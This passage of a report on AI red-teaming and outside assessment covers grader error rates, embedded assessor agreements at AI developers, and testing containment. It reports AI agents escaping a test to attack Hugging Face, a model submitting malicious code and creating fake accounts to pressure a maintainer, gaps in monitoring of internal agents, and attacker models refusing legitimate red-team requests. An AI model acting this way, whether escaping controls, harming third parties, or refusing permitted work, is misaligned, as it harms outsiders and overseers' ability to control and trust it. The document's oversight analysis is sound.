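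| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 10% | 7% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 18% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 8% | 9% | 49% |

Each tool used its own attacks and grader to answer the same question, and their results disagree. GPT-4o looks easy to jailbreak in Garak's results and fairly hard in Giskard's. Three of the tools rank Command R as the weakest model, while PyRIT ranks Mistral Small last. The tools have changed a lot since these tests, so the figures are a poor guide to which one to buy today.

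Some of the disagreement came from the graders. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that the graders had error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One grader counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even in a reply that said the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon after a name.

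### When most of the flags are false

Even a fairly accurate grader can produce a misleading rate when real failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the agent's answers about returns are misleading. The grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 misleading ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones:

reported failure rate = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585, or about 5.9%

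The reported rate is nearly six times the true one, and about 85% of the flags are false. If the shop halves the number of misleading answers, the reported rate falls only to 5.4%, so a real improvement could look like noise. Rerunning the test would not reveal the problem, because the grader would make similar mistakes each time.

If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

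true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures the grader catches, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of safe answers it passes, here 0.95. The formula then gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%, as expected.

When failures are rare, though, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If the shop believed the specificity was 0.96, it would estimate a true failure rate of 2.2%, but at 0.94 the estimate would fall below zero. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 safe answers graded by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore attaches a confidence interval to the corrected rate.

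No formula can help when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that checked a working transaction agent's conversations and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

A grader's error rates may also change with the system it is grading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems that each fail 50% of the time. The grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it misses more failures on one and raises more false alarms on the other, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), applying the same correction to different models can reverse which one looks better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that error also depends on the agent's version. Keeping the same grader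 all year therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between January and December, and the shop needs to check a fresh sample by hand after a major update.

### Graders under attack

Red-teaming results are particularly hard to grade, because attacks often produce strange replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders' verdicts with human labels on the results of five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply did not solve the problem. Combining graders did not solve it either, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

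The sample was unusually difficult because, to save labour, the researchers showed people only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%.

Some attacks unintentionally benefit from grader mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the grader flags any reply. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 300 harmless replies have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

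An attack program that learns from a grader's scores can exploit the grader more directly. Nasr and colleagues warn that graders are machine-learning models too, so crafted text can fool them.

Graders do much better when they have concrete things to check. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks such as deliveries, two students reviewed every automated verdict against a written rubric and the full log, and corrected fewer than 5%. A second AI grader disagreed with the first on only 3.4% of the delivery cases. The students saw each verdict before reviewing it, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. Still, the contrast suggests the shop can trust a grader more on "Did the agent issue a voucher?" than on "Was this answer misleading?"

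Software faults can also hide successful attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026) cites a report in PyRIT's public issue list that PyRIT's graders counted blocked replies and errors as failed attacks, which made the target look safer. If 100 of 300 attempts end in an error, only 200 give results, and if none of those attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5% instead of 1%.

### Tests that the attacking model refuses to write

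When a platform uses an AI model to write its attacks, the model's safety training may stop it from helping. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) reports on an agent from Dreadnode that plans and runs attacks from a plain description of the goal. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, said it sometimes refused legitimate requests because the model behind it treated them as harmful. Models with the strongest safety training refused to write tests on subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

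Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both to write the attacks and to grade them. Dreadnode reported an 85% success rate against Meta's Llama Scout, but a model that grades its own attacks may repeat its misunderstandings. Zhou and colleagues likewise chose GPT models as attackers because some newer models may refuse to write attacks. Neither source measured how often models refuse.

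Grading can run into the same obstacle. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that sending harmful material to companies' models for grading often got accounts suspended.

These refusals matter most for the worst risks, where readers can easily mistake an empty result for a good one. If a platform writes no usable tests about self-harm, its dashboard may show no failures in that category. The report should therefore give the number of attacks sent on each subject. If that number is very low, the shop can ask the vendor to use a different model or have experts write the tests.

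### Keeping records that someone else can use

The network's July 2026 guidance is the fullest official advice on what outside assessors should record. Its ten members include the UK, the US, Singapore and the European Union. The guidance deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do and expressly excludes red teaming, which it leaves for possible later publications. Most of its advice on records would suit red teaming anyway:

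- Keep full logs of the test and of the grader's decisions, because averages alone are not enough.
- Record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and all settings, prompts and scoring rules.
- State whether the model's safeguards were on or off.
- Label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test.
- Run each item several times and report the uncertainty.
- Check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

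The guidance also tells assessors to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise they may tune the test to those particular questions. To catch a badly configured model, they should first compare a few results with published scores and investigate any large difference.

Detailed logs also let other people rescore the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that counted one attack as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, but judged a rival attack on a single reply. An attack that works on 1% of single tries would count as successful about 98% of the time under the more generous rule. The existing logs were not detailed enough to redo the comparison fairly, so the critics had to run new experiments.

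All this takes time and storage, and the network hasn't settled what assessors with small budgets should do first. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's view that assessors should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test data on biological weapons. Without those details, outsiders can't fully reproduce the most sensitive tests, though another trusted assessor with access to the data still could. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the US draft that the network built on, says consistent practices for reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

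Experts can make their work more repeatable by handing over each finding as a test that the client can run. For a voucher attack, the test would include the text of the planted review, the customer's question, the saved starting state and a rule that checks the shop's records for a voucher. The experts should also report how often the attack worked, because if it succeeded in three of 20 tries, the client will need many retries to show that a fix has worked. Some platforms can load such a test directly. Promptfoo, for example, reads its tests from a configuration file, as *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes.

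Long conversations are harder to hand over because the expert's next message may not make sense if the agent answers the opening one differently. The shop can replay the original messages anyway, or it can have an AI model follow the expert's plan and adapt the wording. Using a model is more realistic, but the test is no longer the same. In either case, a pass mainly shows that the old attack has stopped working, so the expert should include some variations. Replaying messages also can't check whether anyone at the shop has started reading the voucher log.

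## Outside assessors at AI companies, case by case

An assessor has to go inside a company and ask questions to learn whether anyone reads its logs. Until 2026, outside assessors of the most capable AI models rarely did this. They usually sent prompts to an unreleased model from their own offices, often for only a few days. During 2026, two developers began to let assessors into their companies, and the published terms show how much the assessors could see, who paid them and what the company could remove from their reports. All these engagements are managed services, though several involve no fee.

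### Short tests before release

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Anthropic included short accounts of both tests in the model's system card.

OpenAI has also given outsiders early versions of its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. It describes this kind of work as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to reach its own assessment.

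The developer decides whether such tests happen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute GovAI, quotes three companies' safety policies. OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 account of company practice presents outside assessors as an addition to internal teams.

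Payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat, at least for METR. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on its site, that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's income, but it can still deny METR access to its next model.

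### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

A second kind of engagement relies more on documents than on model access. Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR reviews the arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redacted passages matter. METR warned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

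METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the version of 11 February 2026 that it originally received and then a revised version of 3 March. It published both reviews and advised readers to use the first. This is a useful precaution, because if a company revises its report and readers see only the final review, they may never learn what the reviewer objected to.

METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on automated research and development, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions.

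In the updated review, METR wrote that the report had no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. This gives limited reassurance, because the report relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company doesn't need to redact evidence it never included, so readers of any such review should also ask what the document left out from the start.

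By November the statements had become more specific. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, describes every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could therefore publish disagreements with the company that had given it access, and Anthropic continued to work with it.

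### One report on four developers

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of private information on how the company used and monitored AI.

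METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

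Other terms also protected the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this removed some interesting supporting details.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the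 company needs the evaluation".

### The first visits

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project separately from the four-company report. Charnock and colleagues describe the project as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and report that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

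The next visit came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August to investigate what the agents had done. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for a few people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

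METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of work by two researchers with deep access. They found several gaps, including that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is a good outcome for an outside assessment, because the company acted on the assessors' finding and the public learned of both.

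Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that visits, like other deep access, put trade secrets at risk and take up employees' time. Visitors may also find something that harms the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. But a developer can control sensitive access more tightly in its own building than over a remote connection. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It also recommends that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that companies give a reason whenever they refuse a request. None of the visits up to the summer of 2026 came close to meeting these recommendations.

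### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

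METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Hugging Face is in early talks to join them. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

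Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redaction notice at the top of the study is the most informative evidence so far on how such terms work in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

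Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they removed. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain how to combine it.

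The redactions matter more because experts who have seen everything remain unsure. If the evidence had clearly pointed one way, readers would lose little by taking METR's word for it. As it is, other experts might interpret the redacted evidence differently, but they can't see it. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" company claims against settled methods, so the public needs the evidence more than an assessor's verdict.

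Anthropic's reason has some merit, though, because a detailed account of how the company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which might increase the risk the study was meant to assess. The subject may also have been close to a worst case for publication. A study of whether anyone responds to warnings from a monitoring system, for example, would probably need fewer commercial secrets.

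*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a harsher criticism, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check and should not have the job at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

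METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR also discloses in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. But neither fact resolves Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could stop doing so, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

### OpenAI's four agreements

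On 22 September, OpenAI set out principles for what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants them to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each case consists of specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors should ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions. They would also test safeguards, with grey-box access. The principles also gave companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

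On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the scope of each agreement:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice. It receives selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.
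- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It chooses its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.
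- Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some wish to stay separate, but the chance of another offer would give Goodfire an unusual reason to keep its client happy.

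OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how they work in practice. It describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, safety-case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

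Transluce can ask to widen the scope of its assessment, but OpenAI makes the final decision. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Future assessors should probably insist on the right to report this, because it gives the company a reason to grant their requests.

Disagreements go first to a contact person at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. This helps guard against a manager who wants to bury a finding, although the final appeal is still to a body within OpenAI's own structure.

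OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who handle secrets, but it gives the tested company a say in who tests it. Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. The protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which generally restrict where an assessor may work for some time afterwards. These periods can protect the company's secrets by covering jobs at rivals, or the assessor's judgement by covering jobs at the company itself.

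All four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that it may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will test at least one such model and tell the committee what they found, but the public will learn only about released models. The public report will therefore leave out dangers that arise before release, which are the main reason for placing assessors inside a company.

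### What assessors may say about their own limits

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, six people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's first visit to Anthropic. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour.

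OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from these reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It can also list questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

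The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody checks a monitoring log at weekends. If no document proves it and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how that affected Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial.

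Meta-transparency, or disclosing what a report leaves out, helps readers most when it is specific. "OpenAI removed some evidence" is true of almost any report. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss at Anthropic is much more useful because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Its statement is stronger evidence than an outside critic's opinion, because Transluce knows what access it was given and has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

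Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed really free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

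Even Apollo faces strict rules on conversations. OpenAI approves a list of employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who is not on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considers the four partners credible, but he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord. He finds this plausible but worries that the company is quietly replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

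OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there is a process for turning what they learn informally into statements from the company. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

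Both descriptions can be accurate. Six people with selected training data and monitoring records can examine a specific claim more deeply than any test before release. But they can't easily stumble on a problem outside the scope, as an employee reading Slack might. In the detection model, the agreements raise p for the faults they cover and do less to raise c.

On 29 September, Apollo Research called employee-equivalent access necessary for meaningful outside testing. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, such work "may not amount to much". In November, Apollo accepted less, and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. That is a reasonable choice for an assessor who hopes the next agreement will be better, but the first terms could become the norm. Transluce also hopes for a better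 agreement, and says OpenAI intends to allow a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before announcing these agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

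The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even by people whose job is to talk to assessors. But the effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. If they believe that a mistake in talking to an assessor could get them fired, they will probably say less. A list of approved contacts might reassure the people on it, who know they have permission, but it would make everyone else more cautious.

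### Tests that reached real systems

Outside testing can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

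The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Both choices have ordinary justifications, since a model with its safeguards on may refuse to show what it can do, and many realistic tasks require internet access. Together, they left little to prevent a mistake from affecting a stranger's computer. Anthropic had supplied the model and the institute ran the test, so they shared responsibility for the outcome. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

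The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though, when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. An assessor can't rely on instructions to keep a test contained. The test environment has to enforce the limits, and somebody has to check them before the run starts.

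Poor containment also occurs in AI companies' own tests. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal OpenAI test, and outsiders became involved only afterwards. Charnock and colleagues cite incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI in which weak monitoring or containment let agents escape their restrictions. After these events, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

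METR has had other security problems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but treated both as near misses. An assessor with access to unreleased models is an attractive target, so developers have a legitimate reason to want the most sensitive work done in their own offices.

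A testing contract should therefore say who decides whether the test can reach the internet, who watches it while it runs, who can stop it and who must warn any outsider it affects. Before the test, the developer has to tell the assessor what the model can do without its safeguards, and the assessor has to tell the developer what the test environment connects to, because each knows its own system best. These questions also apply to platforms, perhaps more strongly, because software can make thousands of attempts overnight with nobody watching. If the shoe shop's test agent can send email, for instance, the shop should make sure the agent can't write to real customers.

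### What the case records cannot show

The published cases are encouraging, because companies let assessors in and the assessors reported real faults, but they cover only developers that chose to cooperate and assessors those developers chose to admit. Nobody publishes a list of the assessors a company turned away or the requests that went unanswered. A fifth company could have withdrawn from METR's four-company report without readers knowing, because any participant had the right to leave silently.

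METR's list of model evaluations also shows how much outside assessment depends on the developer's consent. Of 15 reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were done without the developer's involvement and covered DeepSeek or Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. An assessor can buy ordinary access to a closed model after its release, but it needs the developer's permission to see the model earlier or look inside it.

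The cases also don't show how many faults the assessors missed. METR and Redwood found gaps at OpenAI, so their visit was worthwhile, but an unknown number of others may remain. A company with few published findings may be safer than its rivals, or may have given its assessors less to examine. METR took part in seven of the 11 engagements below, so the cases are much better evidence of how one careful non-profit works than of what an ordinary paid firm would do.

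The table compares the terms. METR takes no fee for its assessments, and dashes mark terms that remain unclear.

| Engagement | Length | Access | Fee from developer | Company's control over the report | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | Model before release | — | — | Short accounts in Anthropic's system card |
| METR, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (2025–26) | Varied | Private drafts and other internal evidence | None | Redaction of non-public information, which METR can disclose in its latest reviews | Several reviews, some critical |
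| METR, four-developer risk report (2026) | One-month window | Best internal models, raw reasoning, company information | None | No approval of the report, but redactions and silent exit | One joint report |
| METR, Anthropic's agent monitoring (March 2026) | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring system | None | — | Public account of the exercise |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident (July–August 2026) | Six days | On site at OpenAI, without the model involved or direct infrastructure data | None to METR | — | Report on the agents' behaviour |
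| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's agent monitoring (2026) | Two people, three weeks | Deep access to monitoring | None to METR | — | Report in October 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Ongoing, six people | Employee-like | None | No veto, but redactions | Research-acceleration report in November 2026, with most of the key evidence removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and approved staff | — | Redactions, possible delay, and attestation of what employees say | Two reports planned |
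| METR at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | — | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | None | Redactions and possible delay | Assessment planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Redactions, possible delay, and no results on internal-only models | Report planned |
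| Goodfire at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | — | Model internals during training | — | Redactions and possible delay | Findings planned as work proceeds |

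## Who owns the testing software and who holds its results

Most organisations will never have an assessor work in their offices. A shoe shop, for example, has to buy testing on the ordinary market, where it has little information to help it choose a supplier. If it picks a platform, it should also find out who owns the software, because the owner may train the model the shop wants to test.

### What surveys of the market can show

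The UK government calls this market AI assurance, which covers products and services that measure how trustworthy an AI system is and communicate the result. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supplied it in Britain, employing about 12,600 people and contributing £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in assurance, up from 17 in an earlier government study. The largest group, 225 firms, developed AI themselves. The rest were 182 diversified firms and 33 that had adopted AI in-house.

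Assurance is much broader than safety testing. A consultant who helps a company write an AI policy counts as a supplier without testing anything. DSIT divides what the firms sell into advisory services, including training and help with procedures, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. These groups don't match the division between managed services and platforms, and a red-teaming firm that brings its own software could fit in either group. Only 35% of the business leaders surveyed, who are potential buyers, were familiar with red teaming, compared with 94% for performance testing.

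The report combines an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 more, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. The headline numbers depend heavily on definitions and assumptions. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 companies, but also counts 161 UK-based assurance firms in the same analysis. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion for 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, whereas the forecast ten months earlier was £6.53 billion if growth continued at its recent rate.

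The shop cannot tell from any of this which supplier is good. Nobody gave the suppliers a system with known faults and counted how many they found, so the surveys can measure the size of the market but not the quality of the work. DSIT acknowledges that quality is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics. The 2025 roadmap describes these as tools that "may utilise" such metrics, which is a stronger claim because a tool can mention a bad metric without using it. The finding is also weak evidence about red-teaming software because it concerns governance tools.

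Another government study, DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), used machine learning to find and classify companies from web data. This method can find small firms that a questionnaire would miss, but it relies largely on how firms describe themselves. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists unequal information among the market's main problems. In *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, the consultant Tim Gordon suggests that more assurers were probably still working out what to do than doing assurance work.

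DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports what a group of UK regulators learned about practice from interviews with suppliers. Larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit, while smaller ones often reviewed only a client's governance. Many found it hard to get access to clients' systems and data, especially when the client had bought its AI from another company, as the shoe shop did. Some dealt with this by placing their own staff in the client's team, and others had the client include access for assessors in its contract with the developer.

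Two of the regulators' other findings bear on independence. Many providers said their clients buy assurance mainly for reputation, and such clients would prefer a good report. Many providers also sell fixes for the weaknesses they find, which gives them an incentive to report more weaknesses. The regulators had also wanted to know how firms prove that their services work, but none of their five published findings answers that.

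According to DSIT, companies may withhold information from assessors because they want to protect trade secrets or launch quickly, or because they don't realise that their systems are risky. Some also fear revealing too much because nobody has settled what an assessor needs to see. A UK consortium of professional and industry bodies will try to settle this in its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. DSIT judged it too early to accredit firms.

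### The sale of Promptfoo

With so little information about quality, a buyer may reasonably choose a tool that many others already use. Promptfoo was one of the most popular tools when OpenAI bought it.

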